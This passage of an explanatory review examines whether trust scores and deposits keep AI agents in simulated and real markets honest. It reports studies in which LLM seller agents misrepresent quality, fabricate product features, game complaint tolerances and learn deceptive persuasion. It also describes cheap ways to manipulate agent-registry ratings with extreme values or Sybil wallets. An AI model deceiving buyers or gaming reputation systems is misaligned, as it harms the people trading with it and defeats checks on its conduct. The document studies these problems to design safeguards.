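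Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores from how often pairs of models gave the same answers. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality, the models recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. They recovered only 2% with scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, because their answers differed too much. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers, reasoning or both, they recovered 40% to 80%.

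The researchers rank similarity's 72% result second among the mechanisms, just above mediators. But they tested it only in the Prisoner's Dilemma and compared it with CoopEval's averages over four games. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, mediators scored 0.83 and repeated play 0.77, so similarity would rank fourth, ahead only of reputation. The two studies also used different sets of models.

Markets are another proposed way to coordinate language models. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a market-making framework and reports gains in accuracy on tasks where all the agents are looking for the same correct answer. Those tasks depend on agents pooling what they know, so the gains are weak evidence that a market would help agents such as the two purchasing agents, each of which earns more by cheating the other.

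## Simulated markets where agents exploit the trust score

An agent can earn a good trust score by dealing honestly, but it gets the same reward if it finds an easier way to look trustworthy. Trust feedback might therefore start a contest in which cheats learn to fake a good record and other agents learn to catch them. The agents in CoopEval could defect, but they couldn't misreport what they had done. In several simulated markets, sellers can mislead buyers because they know more about what is for sale.

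### An argument about faking

*Half-baked alignment idea*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, sets out the objection and some replies. The user ozb proposed training AI agents in a simulated world where they need one another's help to obtain food and can expect to meet agents much smarter than themselves. ozb hoped that agents would treat weaker agents well because they would want stronger ones to do the same for them. An agent would do well if others chose to work with it, and no outside judge would measure cooperation.

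Another user objected that this rewards agents for convincing others they are cooperative, whether or not they are. If one agent in an honest population discovers a new way to deceive, it profits until the others learn to detect it, and then agents start looking for the next trick. Training might produce agents that are good at deception and suspicious of everyone.

ozb accepted that there would be such a contest, as there is among people, but argued that genuine altruism is hard to fake, so it can pay to have some of the real thing. Designers could strengthen this effect by making cooperation very rewarding and keeping competition for resources low. The critic doubted that the agents would stay cooperative if they later found themselves somewhere with scarcer resources and smaller rewards for cooperating.

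The participants also discussed letting agents vote to remove those that behave badly. The critic pointed out that an agent could build a swarm of simple agents to vote with it (a Sybil attack). One suggested defence was to give votes to people, with AI agents holding only as much authority as people entrust to them. Another was to inspect logs of each agent's actions and reasoning. The critic replied that if people could reliably tell good reasoning from bad, they could train agents on that directly and wouldn't need the simulated society.

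The disagreement is mostly about whether behaving well takes less effort than faking it, because a trust score favours whichever is easier. The discussion includes no data on which is easier for AI agents.

### What sellers said and what they did

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, looked for this kind of exploitation in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online market where GPT-4o agents act as both buyers and sellers. Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version of the market five times. The platform fixed the prices:

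| Product | Cost to make | Price | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low quality | $2 | $3 | $4 |

A seller makes $4 on an honest high-quality sale and $1 on an honest low-quality one. If it advertises a low-quality product as high quality, it makes $6 and the buyer loses $4. Buyers discover the true quality only after paying. They then give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which appears on the seller's public record after a delay. Later in the game, sellers can replace their record with a blank one.

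To measure intent, Lei and colleagues put five questions to every seller in every round, each with one exploitative and one honest answer. They kept these exchanges out of the sellers' memory so that the questions wouldn't influence later decisions. In the market with ratings alone, sellers chose the exploitative answer this often:

| Opportunity described in the question | Exploitative answers |
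|---|---|
| It is the last round and ratings are about to be deleted | 100% |
| A new identity would erase a bad record | 63.4% |
| The market has just opened and buyers know nothing about sellers | 43.4% |
| Low prices now would build a reputation to use later | 23.2% |
| Ratings take time to appear | 16.2% |

Some of the questions were leading. Sellers had to imagine that the current round was the last, so the 100% shows how GPT-4o answers a hypothetical question and isn't evidence that every seller was following a plan to cheat. For the question about new identities, sellers were told that they had already collected many bad reviews for fraud, whatever their real records. The question about low prices described something that sellers in this market couldn't do.

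The sellers behaved less exploitatively than their answers suggested. They had all said they would switch to low quality in the last round, which would have left no high-quality products. In the ratings-only runs that Lei and colleagues later compared with warrants, however, the average number of high-quality products never fell below 13. The number of low-quality products fell from 48 in the first round to between 10 and 13 in every later round. Deception still became a more common theme in the sellers' written reasoning in the last three rounds, as the theory of games with a known end would suggest.

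The paper gives two figures for actual cheating and doesn't explain the difference. In the results on intent, 26% of listed products carried false claims of high quality, but in the comparison with warrants, 13% did.

TruthMarketTwin is also a poor test of whether ratings can deter cheating. The buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so no seller ever lost a sale because of a bad rating. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller maximizing only profit should have cheated on every product. The sellers may have held back partly because their instructions suggested that a better rating could attract more buyers.

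### What a deposit changes

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a staked warrant to a product. A buyer who received something worse than advertised could challenge the warrant for $1 and claim the deposit, which was $8 for a high-quality claim. The seller's profit on each product is then

profit = P − C − xE

where P is the price of the advertised quality, C is the cost of what the seller really made, and E is the deposit. The value of x is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges the claim, and 0 otherwise. Three cases matter:

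| Sale | Seller's profit |
|---|---|
| Honest high-quality product | 8 − 4 = $4 |
| False high-quality claim, no challenge | 8 − 2 = $6 |
| False high-quality claim with a warrant, challenged | 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 |

If buyers challenge a share p of false warranted claims, each false claim earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average. This is less than the $4 from an honest claim when p is above 1/4. Buyers have good reason to challenge, since a successful challenge turns a $4 loss into a $3 gain.

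But the threshold of 1/4 applies to a single product, and low-quality products are cheaper to make. With its budget of $18 per round, a seller can make either nine low-quality products or four high-quality ones and one low-quality one. Nine false claims earn 54 − 72p, and the honest mix earns 17. If deposits don't come out of the same budget, honesty earns more only when p is above about 0.51.

A seller can also lie without attaching a warrant. Lei and colleagues show that this stops working if buyers reject any claim of high quality that lacks one. Honest sellers then attach warrants, which cost them nothing, and buyers challenge every false claim, so no one gains by doing anything else. The penalty comes in the same round as the lie, so it deters lying even in a round that sellers know is the last.

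The warrants made a large difference in the simulation:

| Average per run | Ratings alone | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| False high-quality claims sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Honest high-quality products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' net gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Buyers gained $709 more with warrants. Only about $127 of this came from the fall in false claims, and nearly all the rest came from an increase in honestly described, high-quality products.

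Sellers seem to have lost few deposits, if any. The 14 remaining false claims earned them $84, the full $6 each, and the buyers' total includes no compensation. Unless the published totals leave out penalties, either sellers lied only about products without warrants or no one challenged their false claims. The possibility of losing a deposit, or just reading about it in the instructions, was apparently enough to change what they made.

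Lei and colleagues then tested both versions under financial pressure. At the start of each run, they posted a message to the sellers about rising platform fees, a price war or a large loan payment due in seven days.

| Pressure | False claims, ratings alone | False claims, with warrants | Buyers' net gain, ratings alone | Buyers' net gain, with warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
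| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Warrants nearly eliminated false claims in two of the three cases but hardly reduced them in the price war. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the price war reducing profit margins, which they say makes honesty less attractive. But the messages didn't change any actual price, cost or fee, so margins could have affected honesty only through the sellers' reasoning.

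With ratings alone, sellers made far fewer false claims under pressure than the 45.8 they made without it. This drop can't be attributed to pressure, because the pressure runs also let sellers message one another, which the earlier runs didn't. The tests still allow a comparison of the two versions of the market under the same pressure.

### Punishing sellers when nobody knows the truth

Warrants need someone who can establish whether a claim was false, but a platform often can't check, for example, whether a jacket is waterproof. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for platforms that see only customer complaints. Complaints are imperfect evidence because some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

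Their test market used real catalogues from 3,350 brands. Each seller was a language-model agent that saw some of its product's true features and wrote a listing to compete with its rivals. The researchers counted an added feature as a fabrication if the full catalogue entry didn't support it. The models were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features the agents added were false even when they were told to be honest. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction, and the only one that helped much was a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty. The warning worked only on GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, which still fabricated 48% and 43% of the features they added when told to win at all costs. Language-model buyers offered little protection, since all four models usually preferred a listing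 with invented features to an honest one for the same product.

The penalty, called CARP, lowers a seller's reputation r, a number between 0 and 1. With the researchers' settings, it is

penalty = m(1 + 3.6r)(D − 0.075)

where D is the seller's complaint rate and m sets the overall strength. There is no penalty if D is 0.075 or less. This tolerance protects honest sellers, who receive mistaken complaints from about 5% of their buyers. A seller with complaints from 20% of its buyers is 0.125 above the tolerance. It pays a penalty of 0.35m if its reputation is 0.5, and 0.575m if its reputation is 1.

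Punishing trusted sellers more for the same complaint rate makes sense because buyers in the model are less likely to question their claims. When two sellers have equal complaint rates, the one with the better reputation may therefore be deceiving buyers more. The platform can't measure this effect from complaints alone, so Yang and colleagues had to assume how strong it is.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP. They kept 96% under three standard methods for scoring reputation or detecting changes in behaviour, 91% under a strong flat penalty, and 89% under CARP without the tolerance. CARP also scored best on all four models on a measure that combined harm to buyers with damage to honest sellers. It can protect buyers even from a seller that keeps lying, because a seller with a low reputation sells less.

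Getting the sellers to stop lying was harder. With CARP in place, agents that received only a neutral reminder to review their work fabricated about as much as agents facing no penalty. Fabrication fell only when Yang and colleagues followed a drop in reputation with a note, called SPARC, that attributed the drop to the last change to the listing and told the agent to reverse it. In a longer-lasting version, they also told the agent never to restore that change. Compared with agents that faced no penalty, this cut fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

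Yang and colleagues describe the result as self-interested honesty, because the note mentions falling reputation and sales but never honesty. That is partly fair, since agents receive the note only if they lose something by lying. But the note also supplies the hardest part of the reasoning, along with instructions on what to do. The models didn't work out from their own falling scores that lying was hurting them. A platform could impose the penalty, but it would usually depend on sellers to install the note in their own agents.

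When the prompt explained in advance that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, the agents often cited this as a reason to correct themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false. As in TruthMarketTwin, what the agents wrote was a poor predictor of their behavior.

The researchers also told some agents about the tolerance and instructed them to lie as much as they could without exceeding it. The agents misjudged the limit and lied too much, so their reputations collapsed. They misled 24% to 35% of buyers under CARP, and two of the standard reputation rules limited deception about as well. An agent that calculated the limit perfectly would mislead about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The tolerance therefore lets a skilled cheat keep misleading a small share of buyers indefinitely, but current agents do more harm by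 trying to exploit it clumsily than a perfect cheat would.

CARP would be harder to run in a real market. The platform uses the sellers with the fewest complaints against them to estimate the rate of mistaken complaints, which works best when nearly honest sellers are the largest group. In a market where most sellers lie, as these agents did without the note, the estimate could be too high unless the platform adjusts for it or already knows the error rate. Rivals might also file false complaints on purpose, whereas the model includes only accidental ones. Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers and live trials to future work.

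### Price wars and false identities

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated two ways for a market of agents to fail. In the first, called The Crash, five firms sold the same product for 365 days. Each unit cost 1 to supply, and each customer looked at a few firms and bought from the cheapest. The researchers ran each setting three times. When customers compared three firms, the results depended heavily on the model:

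| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price relative to unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The firms run by Gemini undercut one another until they were selling at a loss, and the survivor then raised its price. A trust score wouldn't have prevented this, because a firm can drive out its rivals by cutting prices without cheating any customers.

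Karten and colleagues instructed some firms to hold their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When customers saw only one firm each, three of these "stabilizing firms" were enough to keep bankruptcies at or below 20% for all three models. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt even when every firm had this instruction.

The simulation's costs may explain part of that failure. Each firm started with 500 units of cash, paid 2 per day in overheads and lost 5% of its cash to a daily tax. By the paper's profit formula, a firm that sells nothing runs out of money in about 51 days, even if it never sets a price below cost. When every customer can find the cheapest firm, the others may sell almost nothing. A shared price floor is also risky, since it can turn into a price cartel.

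The second market, The Lemon Market, did include a trust score. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and one dishonest operator controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. These sellers advertised poor cars as better ones, and the operator gave a seller a new identity once its rating fell too low. Karten and colleagues built this fraud into the simulation, so it tests the buyers' defences, not whether an agent would come up with the scheme on its own.

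New identities started with a rating of 0.8 out of 1, which made them valuable to cheats. Friedman and Resnick's analysis suggests that newcomers should start with a lower rating, although this would also hurt honest newcomers.

When the operator controlled nine of the twelve sellers, it received only 10% to 17% of revenue. Buyers avoided fraud partly by buying less. They made about 6 bids per round, compared with 10 when there were three false sellers. Honest sellers had near-perfect ratings and false ones had ratings of 0.4 to 0.5, but buyers didn't use this difference consistently. When the operator controlled six sellers, telling buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut its revenue share by roughly 30%.

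Karten and colleagues also trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They made the markets harder as the model improved. In The Crash, its stability score rose from 0.39 to about 0.63. Among competing firms that hadn't received the stabilizing instruction, 68% survived, up from none before training.

Training made less difference against fraud. The model recognised 88% of the false sellers before training and 92% afterwards, although it faced more of them by the end. It still bought from false sellers 11% of the time.

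On the paper's overall measure, which combines stability, resistance to fraud, market survival and profit, training raised Qwen's score from 0.47 to 0.79. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. The comparison is uneven because only Qwen had trained in the kinds of market used for the test. It also trained against fixed copies of the base model, and the fraud followed a set pattern. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it against opponents that keep adapting, which was the LessWrong critic's concern.

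### Making cheating pay less

The more successful remedies changed the payoff from cheating as well as the contents of the record. Lei and colleagues' warrants can turn a $6 profit into a $2 loss, CARP turns excess complaints into lost sales, and Qwen's training rewarded it for keeping the market healthy. Accurate ratings had less effect when buyers made little use of them or bought everything anyway.

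Agents can still try to look trustworthy under these changes, but a cheat now has to fool whoever rules on a deposit or keep its customers from complaining. In TruthMarketTwin, the software had access to the true quality of every product, so it couldn't be fooled. In Yang and colleagues' market, the researchers programmed complaints to rise with the amount of real deception. A real platform would have to provide both an honest judge and reliable complaints.

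## Trust scores in real agent registries and online marketplaces

In most of the simulated markets, every rating came from a buyer, but real registries don't guarantee that a rater has bought anything. The best-studied registries for AI agents follow ERC-8004, the standard for the Ethereum family of blockchains. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company decides who may write to it.

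### What ERC-8004 records

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed the *ERC-8004* standard in August 2025, and it went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Its backers come from Google, the Ethereum Foundation, the wallet maker MetaMask and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. The standard does not handle payments.

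The standard has three parts. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. A reputation registry lets other accounts post a number about an agent, with labels such as "uptime" to show what the number measures. A validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, such as those by a validator that repeats the agent's work with a deposit at stake. A draft published by Ethereum proposes stronger checks for riskier tasks, which range from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis.

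For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected every entry made up to 13 May 2026 in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
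| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Few of the 173,473 registered agents seem to be operating. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a file. More than 49,000 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, share one description of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent". The shares with a declared service probably overstate how many agents offer a working one, because Xiong and colleagues counted listed services without testing them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* reports that a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, also found many registrations but little real operation.

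Empty entries aren't necessarily fraudulent. Some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them to customers, and one account linked to the platform Nookplot passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 identities. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many independent parties are present. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026, and researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person. If each agent could vote or give ratings, one owner with many agents could outvote dozens of owners with one agent each without breaking any rule.

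### Four conditions for a usable score

The reputation registry stores ratings and averages whichever ones a reader selects, but it doesn't give agents an official score. The standard includes a warning against averaging every rating, and its designers expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues asked whether the raw average could serve as a trust signal anyway, and set four conditions, none of which it meets.

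First, the ratings have to measure the same thing on the same scale. Reviewers use the registry to record star ratings, percentages, yes-or-no checks, response times and even revenue in dollars. Even ratings with the same label can use different scales. Those labelled "review" on Ethereum have a median of 4, but a quarter are 86 or higher, because some reviewers mark out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent that got 5 out of 5 from one reviewer and 100 out of 100 from another would average 52.5.

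Second, a few dishonest ratings shouldn't be able to move the score very far. The registry accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to 0. Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still post several perfect scores. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more ratings of 100 to reach 90. Most real agents need fewer because they have few ratings. The median agent needs one, and between 68% and 88% need no more than five, depending on the blockchain. Using the median rating instead of the mean would protect popular agents, since an attacker would have to supply about half the ratings, but it wouldn't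 do much for an agent with only two ratings.

The third condition is that each rating reflects a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, the researchers also looked for signs that reviewers had paid for an agent's services through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments. Only 6.2% had ever sent anyone a payment of the right type. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid another way, but a buyer reading their ratings can't tell whether they did.

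Finally, manipulating a score has to cost more than it brings in. On Base, a typical paid agent had received $0.70 in traceable payments, about 259 times the median cost of changing its score. Manipulation is therefore cheap, but not necessarily profitable. A cheat gains only if buyers consult the score, and Xiong and colleagues leave open whether the manipulated ratings caused anyone a loss.

### Who wrote the ratings

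An owner can get around the ban on rating its own agent by posting the rating from a new account, called a wallet.

Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing their funding, since a new wallet needs money for transaction fees. They traced the first payment into each reviewer's wallet, then the first payment into the wallet that sent it, and so on. They counted reviewers as coordinated if their money led back to the same source.

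Some of the resulting groups look very suspicious. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, and each gave a score of 100 to ten agents. Seventy-nine of the wallets were never used again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about 74% of all ratings on that blockchain.

The method can also flag honest reviewers. People often get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from the same wallet. The researchers don't say whether they excluded exchange wallets, and they don't estimate how often the method is wrong. It can miss cheats too, since a careful one could fund each wallet from a different source. The headline figures leave out reviewers funded through smart contracts, which are programs that hold and send money. The operator with 80 wallets used such a contract, so the 90.6% may not include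 this clear case.

The payment records on Base give another reason for caution. The method flagged 713 of the 770 ratings there that came with a claimed proof of payment. But 669 of the 770 refer to a real payment, nearly always made through one escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until the work is done. So at least 612 of the flagged ratings refer to a real payment. The reviewers may have paid themselves or copied the details of somebody else's payment from the public ledger. They could also be genuine customers whose wallets were all funded by the same platform.

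Coordinated ratings don't always raise an agent's score. On BNB Smart Chain, agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings usually scored higher once the flagged ones were removed, by a median of 9.1 points. The 20 wallets mostly gave scores of 70, which looks more like an automated routine than a campaign to promote anyone. Manipulation for profit is a better explanation on Ethereum, where 81% of rated agents with a valid file and a declared service had flagged ratings. For those that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the score by a median of 15.9 points. On Base, nearly all rated agents had flagged ratings, including 11,618 of the 11,800 that had no file and so no obvious way to serve a customer.

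The exact share of fake reviewers is therefore uncertain. Even if every flagged reviewer were honest, the mixed scales, missing evidence and low cost of posting a rating would still be problems with the raw scores.

### Proposed repairs

The official page still labels ERC-8004 a draft. In some respects the deployed version is more open to abuse than the earlier draft published by Ethereum. That draft limited scores to the range 0 to 100, which would have ruled out a rating of −155,000. It also required the agent to sign an authorisation for each reviewer, which would have kept out strangers who wanted to damage an agent's score. Owners could still have authorised their own wallets to praise their agents, and the draft included a warning that Sybil attacks would remain possible.

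Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on the main networks. Alchemy, a company that provides software for blockchain developers, reports that the registry was withdrawn for rework and that teams needing validation now arrange it with individual providers. For now, high-stakes work therefore lacks the stronger check that the design calls for.

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales for each label, averages that resist extreme values, and a link between every rating and a payment or task. They would also limit each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They suggest applying that limit to all wallets with a common funder, which would hinder Sybil attackers but also silence honest reviewers who funded their wallets through the same exchange. They also propose a deposit that a reviewer loses if somebody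 successfully disputes its rating. The researchers haven't tested any of these changes.

Another gap is that each blockchain keeps its own ratings. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on one did not predict scores on the other. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities across blockchains, so that a penalty on one also applies on the others, even if the agent later removes the link. An owner could still avoid the penalty by creating a new identity and never linking it to the old one.

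Other developers are building the scoring services that the standard left to them. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a system where agents look up a service or tool before using it, then submit a rating with evidence. Recent ratings count for more, and the score also reflects how much evidence supports it. Chard tested the scoring against simulated agents that lie, collude or disguise bad conduct.

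### Rating sellers by who pays them

Reviews might not be necessary if payments already show whom other buyers trust. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on x402 payments in *Anduin*. They wrote the paper at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Circle would therefore benefit if agents judged one another by payment records.

Anduin starts from sellers that the buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and checks where else those customers spend money. Counting a seller's customers isn't enough, because a cheat can create wallets that buy from its own shop and get the money back.

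Suppose the motor firm's purchasing agent has paid $4 to a parts supplier it knows and is considering a new one. Customer A has paid $8 to each supplier, and customer B has paid $1 to each. Each payment is like a water pipe whose capacity is the number of dollars paid. Water runs from the motor firm to the known supplier, then to customers A and B, and from them to the new supplier. The new supplier's rating is the maximum flow, the most water that can get through. Here it is 4, because the pipe from the motor firm to the known supplier can carry only 4.

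A cheat could create a thousand customers for a fake supplier, but they can't raise its rating unless they have also paid a supplier the buyer knows. To give the fake supplier a rating of 4, they have to spend at least $4 in total with the known supplier. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake supplier's rating can never exceed what its owner has paid to sellers the buyer knows, however many wallets the owner creates.

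The simple version produces many ties because every popular supplier can fill the first pipe, so the researchers tried two variants. One gives each customer its own copy of the first pipe, so the new supplier gets 4 through customer A and 1 through customer B, for a rating of 5. The other combines the two copies into one pipe of 8, and customer A can carry all of it, so the rating is 8. The limit on what a cheat can gain still holds in both variants.

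The data covered 66.1 million payments over 157 days, worth $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent. The researchers computed ratings from 90 days of payments and checked which seller each buyer tried next. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 then tried an established seller they hadn't used before. For each of these buyers, the researchers tested whether the ratings could be used to pick out that seller from a list that averaged 381 sellers. They also calculated the cheapest way to push a fake seller up the lists of all 813 buyers.

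| Ranking method | Buyer's real choice came first | Cost of first place on every list | Cost of a top-25 place on every list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Separate copies | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Pooled copies | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The pooled version predicts purchases about as well as counting shared customers, the method behind many shopping recommendations, and cheating to reach first place costs 23 times as much. Its advantage is smaller against an attacker who only wants a place in the top 25. It also protects large buyers less well than the total suggests. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, which a fake seller would more than recover by winning even 3% of that spending.

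The cost estimates treat payments to honest sellers as lost money, but an attacker that needed the service anyway could build up trust at little extra cost. The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't own any seller the buyer already uses. An attacker could get around this by setting up one honest, cheap service to attract customers, then using it to direct trust towards a dishonest one. Payments from its fake wallets to the honest service would come straight back to the attacker.

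A larger problem is that a score can predict what agents buy next without identifying good sellers. Buyers pay before they know whether the work is good. Repeat purchases are better evidence, but about half the buyer-seller pairs in the data had only one payment between them. Counting the days on which a buyer returned gave the best predictions, ranking the buyer's actual choice first in 25.5% of cases. This method also forces cheats to wait, though the researchers couldn't estimate how much waiting would cost them.

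Anduin gives no ratings to a buyer with no past payments or a seller that no connected customer has tried. Some of the burden of keeping cheats out therefore falls on newcomers, as in the theory of identities that are easy to create.

### What sellers did on eBay

Records of AI agents' conduct cover only months, while researchers have studied ratings between people on the auction site eBay for more than two decades. A good reputation on eBay does earn sellers higher prices. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards, some under the dealer's usual name and some under new ones. Buyers paid 8.1% more under the established name.

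That premium rewards honesty only over many sales. It comes to about $8 on a $100 item, so a seller that took the money and sent nothing would have to lose the premium on about a dozen later sales before it lost more than it gained. A bad record can also reduce the number of sales, which adds to the loss. In a smaller test, one or two negative ratings made no detectable difference to what buyers paid the new sellers, apparently because the lack of a long record had already put buyers off.

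*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time. A typical seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before its first negative rating and shrinking by 8% afterwards. Later negative ratings arrived faster and hurt sales less. This could be because sellers with a spoiled record have less to protect and so make less effort.

They also found that negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. The theory predicts this when a seller knows that its reputation will soon be worthless, and the language-model sellers in TruthMarketTwin gave similar answers when told that a round was their last. But some sellers probably left because their ratings had become bad, and a business failing for other reasons may send parcels late. Whatever the cause, a buyer who trusts a long record is least protected just before the seller leaves, and an agent's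 owner can plan that exit to the minute.

Ratings on eBay also became too positive to be of much use. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* that the median seller had 100% positive feedback. Unhappy buyers often left no feedback, so the share of buyers who left none revealed more about a seller than the ratings did. One reason they stayed silent was that sellers could retaliate with a bad rating. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

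*Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) used that change to test whether more honest ratings improve conduct. Buyers became more satisfied with sellers after the change, but sellers didn't leave the site at a higher rate, so the researchers concluded that existing sellers had started to behave better. This is some of the most direct evidence that trust feedback can change behaviour in a real market, and the improvement came from a rule about who could leave negative ratings for whom.

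### Guarantees behind the ratings

eBay later added a guarantee. Buyers who received nothing, or something other than what the seller had described, could get their money back. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, found that buyers then paid a smaller premium for sellers with eBay's top-rated badge, presumably because choosing an ordinary seller had become less risky. Low-quality sellers left at a higher rate and the remaining sellers improved. The researchers estimate that the guarantee raised the total gains from trade by 2.9%.

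Like the staked warrants in TruthMarketTwin, eBay's guarantee works even against a seller that is about to leave, as long as eBay can still collect from that seller. It also helps new sellers, since buyers risk less by trying them.

eBay could do this because it set the rules, ran the accounts and ruled on disputes. ERC-8004 operates in what Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call an open environment, where agents from different owners use public infrastructure that no central authority governs. Somebody would have to offer the guarantee as a separate service and persuade sellers to put up the money for it.

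Small payments make this harder. Under another Ethereum standard, a third party can hold the buyer's money and judge the work before the seller is paid, but Ramji and colleagues point out that fees and minimums of around $1 far exceed a typical one-cent purchase. For sales that small, it would be cheaper to check a random sample and make the penalty large enough to offset the gains from unchecked cheating. If an inspector checked one sale in a thousand and a false claim gained the seller one cent, the seller would need more than $10 at stake.

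## Effects on people outside the agents' dealings

Two purchasing agents can swap sound parts without harming anyone else, but if two sellers trust each other not to cut prices, their customers pay more. Whether cooperation or competition between agents is good therefore depends partly on how it affects people who have no say in it.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o mini commented on the pitches and chose one, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou did the same with campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. They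 then had GPT-4o check what the models wrote about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles.

The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of wins against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain (points) | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
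| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Some of the increases are tiny. Llama's false sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, while three checks of the untrained model's pitches had found between 18 and 26. Qwen's false posts rose from 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs, and the run with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing.

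The simulated audience also affected the results. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by biography, training still made the models more persuasive and still increased misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric, but election disinformation didn't change on average. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons. That confirms the gain in persuasion, but participants said only which product they would rather buy and weren't asked whether the description had misled them.

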